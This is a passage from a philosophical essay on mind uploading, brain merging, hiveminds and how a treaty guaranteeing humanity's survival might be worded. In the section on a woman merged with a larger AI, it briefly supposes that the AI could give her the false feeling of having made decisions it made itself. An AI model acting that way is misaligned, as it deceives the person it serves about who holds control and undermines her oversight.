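Researchers can test theories of consciousness on people by comparing brain activity when they see something with activity when they miss it. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories, published results from 256 participants that challenged central predictions of both global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Further work of this kind might eliminate one of these theories, but it could not easily show whether an emulation would be conscious. Every human brain has both a certain organisation and living neurons, so experiments on ordinary brains cannot show which of the two matters. Replacing some of a volunteer's neurons with chips would separate the two, but the volunteer, like Chalmers's Dave, would say the same things whether or not their consciousness had changed.

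The second doubt, whether an upload is the same person, is even less open to experiment. Parfit and an animalist could agree about every cell, memory and line of code in an upload and still disagree about whether it was the person scanned. Tests could only show whether the facts each of them cares about are present. Engineers could ask a woman's upload about a childhood holiday that appears in no diary and check the answer with the woman's brother. A right answer would show that the upload carried her memories and was not a mere imitation, which is what a psychological view requires. An animalist could accept that result and still think the woman was dead.

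An upload's own testimony would not settle either question. Testimony is evidence for a claim only if people would be more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. A faithful emulation of a conscious woman would say that it was conscious whether or not it felt anything, because she would have said so. It would also claim to be her, whether or not it was. Khadangi makes a related point about chatbots. When a program writes that it feels uneasy about being erased, human readers draw on their own experience of unease, and so find the sentence more revealing than it is. Unlike a chatbot's words, an upload's would come from a working copy of the processes behind a real person's speech. That is a reason to trust them only if copying those processes also copies the experience, which is the point in dispute.

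One respondent to the practitioner survey remarked that an emulation of somebody with philosophical reservations would be unhappy to learn what it was running on. If engineers faithfully emulated all 22 respondents and asked them again about survival, about 16 would say that they had survived and five would say that they probably hadn't.

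## Whether a merged mind leaves any humans

Emulating 22 people would produce 22 uploads, who could still disagree with one another about whether they had survived. Merging the 22 people might instead leave only one person, even if every memory carried over into the new mind.

### What people mean by merging

The word covers at least four arrangements, which would leave very different numbers of people.

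- People might share information through implants. A woman could silently tell her husband that she wanted to leave a party, and the two would be as separate as if she had sent a text message.
- People might share some experiences. A grandmother could watch a baby's first steps through its mother's eyes.
- Several people might become one subject, meaning one being that has all their experiences together, as someone drinking tea feels its warmth and tastes it at the same time.
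- One person might join a much larger AI that did most of the thinking.

Only the last two would produce a merged mind. The philosophers Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, use the examples of the party and the baby to suggest how easily people might slide from one kind of sharing to the next.

Today's implants are only an early step towards the first arrangement. Neuralink's implant records from 1,024 electrodes, roughly one for every 84 million neurons in the brain, and lets paralysed people control a computer. Twelve people had it by September 2025. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that 256 electrodes let a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer with about 97 per cent of the words correct. He spoke at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary speech. Both devices carry signals from a brain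 to a machine, not from one brain to another. For comparison, some 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, nearly 200,000 for each of Neuralink's electrodes.

Experimenters have linked people's brains, but only very crudely. In a 2019 University of Washington study, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether the falling block should turn. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each yes or no. For a yes, magnetic pulses made a third person, who could not see where the block had to fit, see a flash of light. The link carried only these answers, not what the first two people saw. Five groups of three got it right 81 per cent of the time.

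### The case for the hivemind

Danaher and Petersen want people to stop treating the hivemind as a nightmare. In the broad sense, a hivemind is a group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally, as a close couple or a well-run company arguably does. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, and nobody could recover them as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen think the difference is one of degree, and that a group can unite by sharing beliefs and plans, experiences, or both. To test the extreme, they imagine a collective like the Borg in *Star Trek* that visits Earth but asks people before absorbing them.

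They see several reasons to accept. Merging would remove the barrier between two minds, which even lovers never quite get past. Hard problems increasingly need groups to think as one, and some scientific papers already have no author who understands the whole. People who no longer saw themselves as separate would stop favouring themselves. A collective could also outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders.

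These reasons suit loose hiveminds much better than narrow ones. Two people who merge into one lose the barrier between them, but then neither has anyone to be close to. A solitary mind that treats all its parts impartially is looking after itself, which is not obviously altruistic. Danaher and Petersen reply that the ideal of intimacy does not require separateness. They also grant that dissolving into a hivemind is more like suicide than slavery, though parts of the person's mental life would go on. If so, it is hard to see how the promise of a longer life could apply to anyone who dissolves.

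The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has argued that each of us is a single agent for practical reasons. One body can follow only one plan at a time, so the drives inside it have to converge on one. Danaher and Petersen answer that this depends on present technology, a point Korsgaard accepts. If a link let four bodies act on one plan, the agent might be all four. This is a good reply, but it shows only that merging is possible. Danaher and Petersen advise people to try moderate degrees of merging before doing anything irreversible.

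### Whether those who join survive

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop in 2045 that sells brain enhancements. One package, Merge, gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Turner and Schneider argue that customers who want to become superintelligent should first ask which properties they could not lose without ceasing to exist, because knowingly giving one up would amount to suicide.

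Theories of the self disagree about Merge much as they do about uploading. Turner and Schneider also consider the views that you are a soul and that there is no self. If you are a soul, whether you survive merging depends on whether your soul becomes part of the merged mind. If there is no self, as some Buddhists and David Hume held, merging can't destroy one. Since philosophers have argued about this for centuries, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute, as drug companies have to disclose medical risks. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), Schneider adds that AI companies should not be the ones to decide the future shape of the mind.

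Schneider has also put it more bluntly, saying of adding chips to the brain that "there will be a point at which you end your life", in an article reported by Futurism's *Scientist*. But when asked where that point might be, she said that a line at 15 per cent replacement would seem as arbitrary as one at 75 (quoted in TNW, 2019). The blunt version claims more than humility allows, because on some of the theories there is no such point. Her better argument is that, as with uploads, a customer might die without anyone being able to tell.

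Turner and Schneider also argue against the idea that a mind is a program, which many people who favour merging accept. They say a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind exists at a time and causes things to happen. Supporters of merging can reply that they mean a program running on a particular machine, which is as concrete as a working brain.

### Counting the people inside

Both sides tend to assume that at any moment the merged people are either still there or gone. The philosopher Luke Roelofs's *Combining Minds* (2019) examines a case that makes this doubtful, in which surgeons join two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single mind.

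Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, consider four possibilities for the number of subjects, meaning bundles of experiences that somebody has together, when two brains merge: the number stays the same, there were never any subjects, two become one at a single step, or the change is gradual. Only radical theories of consciousness allow the first two possibilities. A sudden step is hard to believe because one extra connection makes almost no difference to how the brains work. So there is probably a period in which the number of subjects is neither one nor two.

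They make this more concrete with two aliens whose brains overlap. If each has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor, they are clearly two subjects. If they share a million experiences and differ only over a green dot and a red dot at the edges of vision, they look like one slightly disunified subject. If the brains fuse slowly, the aliens move from the first case to the second. Another example is an AI in orbit that runs 200 robots on the ground. With dense connections it might be one subject, and with sparse ones 200 or 201. Calling a halfway case 101 subjects would wrongly suggest 101 ordinary people.

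Many people find it inconceivable that the number of subjects might not be whole, since nobody can imagine being one and a half people. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this contradicts itself, because it asks someone to picture, in one unified act of imagination, experiences that are not fully unified. Their reply removes an objection but doesn't prove that such cases are possible. One serious theory, integrated information theory, always gives a whole number, but it implies that a tiny change in wiring could turn one subject into many.

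Roelofs prefers the view that every collection of particles already has some experience. On this view, merging does not reduce the number of subjects, because there were always vastly many. It changes only how integrated they are. Schwitzgebel (2021), reviewing *Combining Minds*, calls this solution elegant and bizarre, and does not accept that electrons are conscious.

A more modest part of Roelofs's view, that a whole and its part can both be conscious, matters more here. It seems natural to say that a woman and her brain are both conscious, without supposing that there are two separate streams of experience. If Roelofs is right about this, a merged mind and the people in it could both be conscious.

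### Split brains and linked twins

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres between the two halves of the brain. In experiments that began in the 1960s, researchers flashed a picture on the left of a patient's view, so that only the right half of the brain received it. Because the left half usually controls speech, the patient would say that nothing had appeared, while the left hand picked out the matching object. Yet in everyday life these patients mostly behave like one person.

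According to iCog's *split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked in 1971 whether a split-brain patient was one person, two people, or one person who occasionally splits. He rejected all three options and concluded that our ordinary concept of a person fails in this case. Later evidence has not made the case simpler. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, and could answer with either hand, but could not compare an object on the left with one on the right.

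Split-brain cases are good evidence that a mind's unity depends on physical connections and may be partial. They give little support to the idea that new connections would turn two people into one, because the two halves of a patient's brain developed together, in one body with one past, and the surgery leaves deeper structures connected.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are a closer example of two people joining. They are conjoined at the head, and a bridge of tissue links the regions of their brains that relay signals from the senses. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that the twins can report each other's sensory experiences but differ in personality. The *New York Times Magazine* reported in 2011 that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and that Tatiana tried to scrape it off her tongue even when she wasn't eating any.

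The twins' case is real, if limited, evidence that two people can share sensations and remain two. Roelofs imagines a similar case in a passage quoted in the Brains Blog's *3. Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*. Jekyll and Hyde share a body, and when someone pricks its finger, one pain makes Hyde furious and Jekyll curious about the reason. The twins' case cannot show whether they have one taste between them or two similar tastes from one signal. Most public accounts of them also come from their family, doctors and journalists rather than controlled experiments. Because their link formed before birth, their case reveals little about what would happen if two adults with forty years of separate life were linked far more densely.

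### Eight billion people in one mind

Suppose everyone alive merges, one connection at a time, into a single mind that remembers eight billion lives. It remembers marriages and wars from both sides. Thinking of each person for one second would take it more than 250 years.

Whether each person continues psychologically depends on how much of a person is memory. Different people's memories can coexist in one mind, but their tastes, convictions and intentions often can't. Parfit imagines fusing with someone who hates Wagner and always votes the opposite way, while he himself loves Wagner. The result, he says, would be a "tone-deaf floating voter". In a merger of eight billion people, most strong opinions would conflict with someone else's.

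The woman in the earlier example has 4,000 psychological links from one day to the next and needs 2,000 to continue. If 2,500 of her links are memories, and the merger preserves all of those and a tenth of the rest, she keeps 2,650 and continues. If only 1,500 are memories, she keeps 1,750, which is too few. Stretching the merger over ten years would probably let her meet the requirement, because she would not lose half her links on any single day.

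So continuity could hold for all eight billion people, although they would no longer be separate people. Their survival is harder to support on a narrative view of the person. According to Turner and Schneider, those who hold this view, such as Marya Schechtman, require both psychological links and a story that orders a person's life. The merged mind could tell a history that included eight billion childhoods, but it is hard to see how that would be the story of any one of them.

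Membership of *Homo sapiens* and biological descent still depend only on bodies, so a ruler could satisfy both with eight billion linked bodies whose children joined the mind at birth. A shared way of reasoning is the best test of recognisable values for other successors, but it hardly applies to a mind that has only its own reasons to consider. The merged mind would remember being us, so its claim to be human would be more sincere than a built AI's. However, a chain of recognition would hold only until the last person outside the mind had joined.

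### Whether humanity needs more than one person

None of the four criteria, in its basic form, requires separate people, but the merged mind would probably trouble most people because it has none. Finneron-Burns holds that humanity is already over when the only survivors are a man and a woman who cannot rebuild the population. A single mind with no births, no friendships and nobody to disagree with seems an even clearer case of humanity having ended.

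A good objection is that if a plague left one woman alive, few people would say that humanity was extinct before she died. But people would call her the last human, and they would hardly say that a promise that humanity would not die out was being kept. The merged mind differs because it might live for a million years, so it need not be dying out. Even so, only one individual's life would be continuing, and a single fatal accident could end it.

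If a merged mind held all the power, a survival guarantee would make little sense, because the mind would owe the promise only to itself and could release itself at any time.

Roelofs's point about parts suggests a more hopeful possibility. If the members could still form their own opinions, object to a plan, keep a secret and be fond of one another, a plurality would have survived inside the larger mind. That might resemble an unusually close society more than the end of humanity. If they survived only as memories that the whole could call up, there would be no plurality, however rich the memories were. The mind could perhaps divide again into eight billion people, as a stored embryo could become a child, but until it did, they would be only possible people.

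It therefore seems right to require more than one person, though not necessarily many. Eight thousand merged minds, each containing a million people, could befriend one another, argue and bring up new minds. Whether they were human would depend on the other criteria. If instead everyone grew up separately and could join a single great mind at twenty, humanity would survive even if most people eventually merged. There would always be children, and presumably some adults to look after them, with births and quarrels as before.

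A rule requiring a minimum number of subjects would be hardest to apply to partly merged populations, where people would need it most. It would be easier to check whether people can act independently, refuse one another and form relationships.

### One person in a much larger AI

Suppose a woman, Ana, merges with an AI that does a thousand times as much processing as her brain. Her brain does about 0.1 per cent of the total, but the size of her share is a bad measure of whether she is still there. A brain makes up only about 2 per cent of an adult's weight, and nobody thinks this makes the person mostly absent.

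Roelofs suggests a better measure in the Brains Blog's *2. Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*. Roelofs's brain is part of both Roelofs's body and the solar system, but only the body shares its experiences. The brain controls what the body does and responds to what happens to it, but has almost no effect on the solar system. On this measure, a whole shares the experience of a part to the extent that the part is sensitive to the rest, controls it and co-ordinates with it. Roelofs calls these three terms a placeholder for a proper analysis, but they are enough to sort some cases.

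If Ana sets the aims of a merged mind and the AI works out how to achieve them, her role is roughly that of a brain in a body. The AI might make 10,000 decisions a day while she reviews 200, and she could still be in charge, provided the AI would have made the other 9,800 differently if she had wanted something else. If she could come to hate everything the merged mind was doing and nothing would change, she is part of it but has no control over it. The human part is too small to count when the rest would carry on in the same way without it. Many arrangements will fall between these two, and the percentage of decisions the human reviews won't settle whether the human part still counts.

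Ana's impression would be a poor guide to whether she was making the decisions, because the AI could give her the feeling of having decided. Even if the AI made them all, she might still be alive and conscious. One human being would then exist, but that would not make the merged mind human.

Psychological continuity handles merged minds badly because it counts how many of a person's links carry over but ignores how much of the new mind they make up. If all 4,000 of Ana's links carry over into a mind that has a million others, she counts as surviving, although her links make up only 0.4 per cent of it. A ruler could exploit this by absorbing one volunteer into a machine and claiming that humanity had survived, much as a ruler could by copying one citizen eight billion times. Asking how much the merged mind depends on its human part would expose the problem, and so would requiring a plurality.

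If eight billion people each merged with a separate AI and kept setting its aims, there would still be eight billion people, with new powers and perhaps new characters. If they all merged with the same AI, each would have about one eight-billionth of the control over what it did, even if they had equal influence and the AI had no aims of its own. A voter in a world election would have as little control over the result, but she would still make the everyday decisions in her own life.

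## How a guarantee could be worded

Governments made a brief promise of this kind in November 1997, when UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations*. Under Article 3, present generations should "strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation" of humankind, and no one may undermine the nature and form of human life. The declaration isn't binding. Because it doesn't define humankind, a ruler could read it as excluding all six test cases or as accepting most of them.

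A drafter who wanted firmer wording would need to know where the four criteria give different results. The table uses one version of each. Lineage means biological descent from present humans. Continuity means psychological continuity with somebody alive when the guarantee begins. Values means that the successors, as a population, reason about values as we do. Self-identification means that they call themselves human, that existing members freely accept them, and that their community continues ours without a break. Every "passes" for a digital mind assumes that the mind is conscious.

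| Case | Lineage | Continuity | Values | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited descendants | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Scanned upload | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gradual upload | Unclear | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Digital-born person | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Merged mind | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Fails |
| Built AI | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

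The criteria disagree less about three of these cases than the table suggests. Edited descendants fail only the continuity criterion, which every ordinary baby also fails. The gradual upload doesn't clearly fail any criterion, though whether it meets the lineage criterion depends on whether a living body remains. It is not clear that the merged mind meets any of them.

The main disagreements are about the scanned upload, which fails only the lineage test; the built AI, which passes only the values test; and the digital-born person, who passes two tests and fails two. The digital-born case matters most in the long run, because after a few generations almost everyone in a society of uploads would be digital-born. A guarantee that covered the founders but not their descendants would then exclude almost everyone.

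### Combining the criteria

If the guarantee required successors to meet all four criteria, only gradual uploads who kept a living body could pass. Ordinary newborns would fail the continuity requirement, so the guarantee would lapse in about 120 years, when the last person alive at its signing died. The other three criteria make a usable rule without it. They admit unmodified humans, edited descendants and gradual uploads who keep their bodies, and exclude scanned uploads, digital-born people, merged minds and new AIs. This is the cautious choice, and the people it wrongly excluded would be those who had uploaded themselves in good faith.

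If meeting any one criterion were enough, only the merged mind's status as human survival would be in doubt. The oyster-like creatures would qualify by descent, eight billion copies of one citizen by continuity, and Shiller's artificial replacements by their values. A ruler who wanted to get round the guarantee would only have to meet the easiest criterion.

Requiring any two of the tests would admit edited descendants, both kinds of upload and digital-born people, and would exclude a newly built AI. But it would also admit the copies of one citizen, which would pass at least two tests, and nothing explains why the number should be two.

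A core requirement with alternatives attached does better, because each part has a reason behind it. The core could be the capacities that make a population worth calling human at all, and the alternatives could be the different ways of being connected to us:

> Humanity survives as long as there are many separate people who can reason and listen to reasons, and who descend from people alive today, continue the lives of some of them, or grew up in a community that continues theirs without a break.

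This wording includes edited descendants, uploads of both kinds and the children of uploads. It excludes the oyster-like creatures and a merged mind alone on its planet. It also excludes a new AI, though one that had shared people's lives for centuries might eventually qualify. Whether that seems right depends on whether one takes adoption seriously.

The case of the copied citizen still satisfies the clause, because the copies are separate people who can reason and who continue somebody's life. The clause covers where the successors came from, but it also needs to cover which of us have successors. Shkrob (2026) offers terms for this in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, a paper about how later versions of anything, such as an AI system or a company, inherit what belonged to an earlier version. Shkrob follows each line forward through successive changes and calls it dead if at some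 point it has no descendant, preserved if it has exactly one at every stage, and diluted if it always has at least one and sometimes several.

In the copying case, one line is diluted and nearly eight billion are dead. A second clause could therefore forbid a ruler to end the lines of whole peoples or communities. It could not sensibly cover every individual, since many people die childless. It also would not rule out a merged mind. If everyone merged, each person's line would lead to exactly one successor, and all eight billion would count as preserved even though nothing distinguished them any longer. Shkrob acknowledges that the framework does not classify lines that converge, so the guarantee would have to rule out a merged mind through the words "many separate people".

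### Which mistake costs more

Even a good clause leaves doubtful cases, and somebody would have to decide them without knowing the answer. Let q be the probability that certain successors carry humanity on. Suppose a ruler is deciding whether their existence alone would keep the promise, so that nobody else need survive. Refusing leaves things as they are. Accepting brings a gain G if the successors do carry humanity on and a loss L if they don't. The expected value of accepting is qG − (1 − q)L, which is above zero only when

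q > L / (L + G)

| How L compares with G | q must exceed |
|---|---|
| One fifth of G | 17% |
| Equal to G | 50% |
| 4 times G | 80% |
| 20 times G | 95% |
| 99 times G | 99% |

A ruler who wrongly refuses gives up G, so the ratio of L to G is how many times worse a false inclusion would be than a false exclusion. Nobody can measure this ratio, but it is probably well above one when the survival of anyone else depends on the answer. A government can reverse a refusal the next year, but after a false inclusion there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. G is not small, though, if the successors would have lived for centuries without disease.

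Agar's wager about uploading has the same structure but concerns one person. For a whole population, suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that uploads would be conscious, and a 90 per cent chance that conscious uploads would carry humanity on. Then q is 72 per cent, and accepting uploads as the only survivors makes sense only if L is less than about 2.6 times G. If L were twenty times G, the same person would have to refuse until the philosophy of mind was far more settled than it is now.

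Torres thinks nobody could upload themselves, because there cannot be two of the same self. Like other doubts about whether an upload is the same person, this objection concerns whether individuals survive, so it need not lower q.

The rule has a weakness when changes come in series. Suppose a ruler accepts ten successive transformations, and humanity has a 95.5 per cent chance of surviving each one. Each meets the 95 per cent threshold, but if the chances are independent, the probability that humanity survives all ten is only 63 per cent. Each decision should therefore be based on the probability that humanity survives all the changes since the guarantee began, not just the latest one.

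"Counting" as humanity can also mean two things, which call for different thresholds. One is that the guarantee protects a being, for instance by forbidding anyone to delete an upload. Protecting an upload that feels nothing wastes some electricity, but failing to protect one that is somebody could amount to killing her. If failing to protect somebody is five times as bad as wasting the electricity, protection is justified once q exceeds 17 per cent. The other meaning is that such beings alone would be enough for humanity to survive, and that threshold might be 95 per cent or more. A guarantee could protect uploads now without accepting them as a replacement for everyone else. The threshold for political power falls somewhere in between, since a developer could create a million protected minds and give each of them a vote.

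### Bans and free choice

The lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi thought the possible loss enormous, and in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) they proposed a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require governments to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose inheritable genes had been deliberately changed. States could not join with reservations. Annas and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to alter the species should have to prove that the change is more likely to help than to harm, and that only outlawing it first would put that burden on them. They also fear that a new species might see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first.

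They concede that cloning could save humanity if some catastrophe left everyone sterile. But the draft treaty, which is meant to preserve the species, has no exception for that case, so it would forbid what might be the only way to save it.

Europe has a milder rule in force. The Oviedo Convention of 1997 permits changes to the human genome only for certain purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of descendants, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023). *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* describes the convention as notable among binding human rights treaties for addressing the species as well as individuals and society.

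Both texts set their limit at inheritable changes, which leaves a large gap. Scanning and uploading the brain of everyone alive would not breach any article of the draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which dates from a January meeting in New Orleans, comes closer to covering uploads. Its preamble warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". According to its website, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed, among them the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They do not necessarily all oppose enhancement, because the institute alone signs the preamble, the signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles that follow, and none of those principles mentions altering human bodies or genes. One principle does bar legal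 personhood for AI systems and says that developers should not design systems that deserve it. That would exclude the built AI. Whether it would exclude an upload depends on whether an upload is an AI system or a person running on a computer.

A rule based on choice would separate the two things that the preamble puts together:

> Any adult may alter or upload themselves. Nobody may alter, upload or replace another person without that person's consent, or pressure them to agree.

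Under this rule, a man could replace his failing neurons, but a ruler who replaced a reluctant population would break the guarantee. The rule does not cover embryos, who cannot choose, so inheritable editing needs its own clause. That clause could ban such editing completely, as the draft convention does, or allow it for removing serious diseases and require long follow-up before anything more ambitious.

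The preamble's wording is vague, but "altering humanity" describes a harm to a population, which the choice rule does not cover. Eight billion people could each make a free and sensible decision and together end *Homo sapiens*, though none of them had decided to. A guarantee that permits individual choice still has to specify whether that outcome would be acceptable.

### Keeping unmodified humans alongside successors

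The guarantee could avoid most of these questions by requiring that a population of unmodified humans always exist, whoever else existed beside them. Courts would then not have to decide whether uploads are enough, because the guarantee would not depend on them. This would satisfy everyone who accepts a biological criterion, and those who don't would lose little.

Torres calls this the coexistence view, as opposed to the replacement view, on which posthumans should take our place. Torres accepts that the two views are distinct but thinks coexistence would lead to replacement. In a world run by posthumans, ordinary people would have no role in technology, science, the economy or politics, yet would still consume resources that the posthumans thought they could put to better use. Torres sees no reason to expect ordinary people to last more than a brief moment in such a world.

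Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, adds that the danger might come earlier, during the handover. Torres claims that almost none of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people want a superintelligence or any other digital posthumanity in charge, and that its advocates have not thought hard about how everyone else would react. Torres is describing a war that might happen, not recommending one. The claim about public opinion is too sweeping to be a measurement, but a transition could cause a war without offending everyone. Annas and colleagues feared similar violence between the altered and the unaltered.

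Hughes (2026), one of the four transhumanists whom Agar set out to refute in 2010, answers part of this in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*. He thinks the boundary between human and posthuman is arbitrary, since people have been changing what their bodies can do since they mastered fire, and no vaccine or cochlear implant has created a species with interests of its own. Enhanced people would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund. A woman with a neural prosthesis and a gene therapy against ageing would still vote, pay taxes, grieve and be somebody's daughter. Hughes therefore expects no separate group of posthumans who could decide that everyone else was an obstacle.

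This argument is persuasive about the first few decades of moderate enhancement. It applies less well to uploads who think a thousand times faster than their biological relatives, and Hughes himself sides with Agar on machines. He argues that a moral community should admit beings who are ready to live with us in rough equality under moral codes that both sides can understand. Even if the boundary is arbitrary, a guarantee that reserves a place for "unmodified humans" has to draw one. It might specify, for example, that people still count as unmodified if they have had vaccines, implants, or treatments that their children do not inherit.

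A supporter of coexistence could also reply that Torres describes a world without a guarantee. Being useless is dangerous only if those in power are free to act on it. Keeping the promise would also take few resources, since a civilisation that could collect all the Sun's light would give up only about one part in two billion by leaving the Earth's share alone. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that, once AI can do everything people can, a dominant institution could faithfully pursue almost any goal for millions of years. Protecting a population of humans could be one such goal. But the paper assumes that engineers will have learned how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which they can't yet do, and it considers only what is feasible, not what is likely. So Torres's objection defeats coexistence as a hope but not as an enforced rule, though nobody can yet guarantee the enforcement.

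Coexistence has another problem, which doesn't involve any hostility. Suppose 2 per cent of unmodified people freely choose alteration each year, and that births among the rest otherwise replace deaths. Eight billion people would become four billion in 35 years and about 19 million in 300. After a thousand years, 13 would be left. A ruler could stop this only by forbidding people to leave, which would make them prisoners of a promise made for their benefit. It would be fairer to protect the possibility of being unmodified:

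> Unmodified humans shall always have enough land, wealth and self-government to live as they choose, and to bring up children who are free to stay or go.

The guarantee mentions self-government because a ruler could otherwise satisfy it by keeping fifty people in an enclosure. If the unmodified population still died out through its own free decisions, the question of whether the successors count as humanity surviving would return. Coexistence postpones the choice of a criterion, perhaps for centuries, and lowers L because a mistake about the successors can still be corrected in the meantime. If a healthy unmodified population cut L from twenty times G to the same size as G, the confidence needed to recognise successors would fall from 95 per cent to 50 per cent.

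### Who applies the criterion

The ruler bound by the guarantee should not judge whether it has been kept. Annas and colleagues want a body representing everyone on the planet to decide about altering the species, and observe that the United Nations is the only current candidate. Hughes prefers the democratic state. He proposes what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines, in which governments watch how a machine mind behaves, examine its values and extend its legal status as it earns trust. A world body is harder for one government to capture but much slower. Hughes's plan depends on democracies still being strong enough to refuse entry. He is pessimistic about that because he thinks billionaires already wield superhuman power over governments.

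Shkrob's main result limits how far a purely factual test, such as an unbroken causal history, can replace a judge. A description of a system's changes can show which later things are compatible descendants of an earlier one, but a separate rule is needed to determine which of them inherit its status. If the description contains a symmetry that swaps two descendants and leaves everything else in place, a rule that uses only the description must give the status to both or to neither.

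Shkrob's clearest example is from algebra. The expression x² + 1 can't be factorised using real numbers, but with complex numbers it splits into x − i and x + i, where i is a square root of −1. Swapping i and −i throughout changes nothing in the algebra, so no algebraic fact makes one factor the true successor. Shkrob also imagines an AI agent with delegated authority whose operators replace it with two copies, only one of which can exercise the authority. To pick one, the operators need something from outside the structure, such as a rule that names the copy launched under a particular record. Describing the copies in finer detail could reveal a difference between them, but it would not show that the difference mattered.

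The proof is short and, as Shkrob says, follows directly from the definitions. Edited descendants and uploads are also not mirror images of each other, so the theorem does not require a guarantee to treat them alike. Still, the more general lesson is that a complete and accurate family tree would show that both populations came from us without settling which of them may count as humanity.

Humanity can have several successors at once, so a judge could usually recognise them all. The problem is more serious when only one holder can have a status. If a member of the deciding body uploaded herself and ran on two computers, both uploads would remember taking the oath, and nothing about them would show which should keep the seat. The rules would have to settle this in advance, and a simple rule such as "the one that started first" would be good enough.

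In Shkrob's framework, a judge who has wrongly excluded someone can correct the mistake later by recognising a descendant, provided the line still exists. A judge who refuses to count a population of uploads should therefore forbid anyone to delete them, so that the refusal can still be corrected. The framework has no procedure for withdrawing recognition, and in practice a false inclusion might also be irreversible. Shkrob also notes that a final list of who is included does not show the order of the decisions. A guarantee should therefore require a dated record, because only that can show that a later admission corrected an earlier error.

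### Amending the guarantee

A guarantee that nobody can change would bind people a million years from now to the opinions of whoever wrote it. UNESCO's declaration calls for future generations to have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems, in the article just before the one about perpetuating humankind. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* similarly says that AI must not irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future. But if a guarantee could be changed freely, it would not guarantee anything. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a middle course, in which only certain people's decisions can change an institution's goals. A guarantee worded this way would have to specify who those people are.

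Altered people have a good claim to be among those who can amend the guarantee. They might be nearly everyone, and they would be living under rules that other people wrote long ago. But they also have an interest in a clause saying that humanity survives even if only altered people remain, and, as Agar warned about radical enhancement, they would judge that clause by values that the change had given them. If they alone could amend the text, they could vote to remove its protection for unmodified people, while if only unmodified people could amend it, a few thousand of them might control the status of billions.

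Dividing the power by subject deals with most of this. Weakening the protection of unmodified humans would need a majority of them as well as a majority of everyone. Changing the protection of uploads would need the uploads' agreement. Neither group could veto the other's membership or be abolished by being outvoted.

A series of small amendments could still make the guarantee meaningless. Suppose that "unmodified" means having no more than 1 per cent of one's genes edited, and that each generation doubles the limit because the last doubling did no harm. The seventh doubling would take the limit past 100 per cent, so it would no longer restrict anything. This would take about two hundred years, and no single vote would have more than doubled the limit. The defence, as with chain and anchor rules, is to compare every proposal with the original text. The required majority could also rise with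 the distance from that text, so that a move to 2 per cent needed two thirds of the vote, a move to 4 per cent needed four fifths, and anything further needed every community to agree.

Changes in interpretation are harder to catch because they leave the text alone. Computers could preserve the words of a guarantee without error for millions of years, and "human" might still come to mean something that the people who wrote it would have rejected. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests preserving minds as well. Whenever a new kind of case arose, the institution would start up a fresh copy of an AI or an emulated person whose original values had had no chance to drift. It could give several copies different information, let them argue, and rely on a majority to cancel out random errors.

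The panel judging a survival guarantee might be made up of emulations, so the guarantee would rely on beings whose own standing it had to decide. This is only partly circular, since an emulation that felt nothing could still report accurately what its original would have said. The greater danger is that the method would fix the original values too firmly. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that an extreme version would have to halt progress in philosophy, to prevent any reasoning that might change the institution's values. Minds from 2050, woken in 2900 to judge people unlike any they had met, would also need a long education to understand the question, and by the end they might no longer think as they did in 2050.

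So the panel would be safer with limited powers. It could delay an amendment or a new interpretation for one generation and publish its reasons, and the people alive at the end of the delay would vote again. It could also hold the unmodified population's veto in trust if that population disappeared. Otherwise the veto would lapse with its last member, and a majority could wait for that to happen and then rewrite the clause that had protected the unmodified population.
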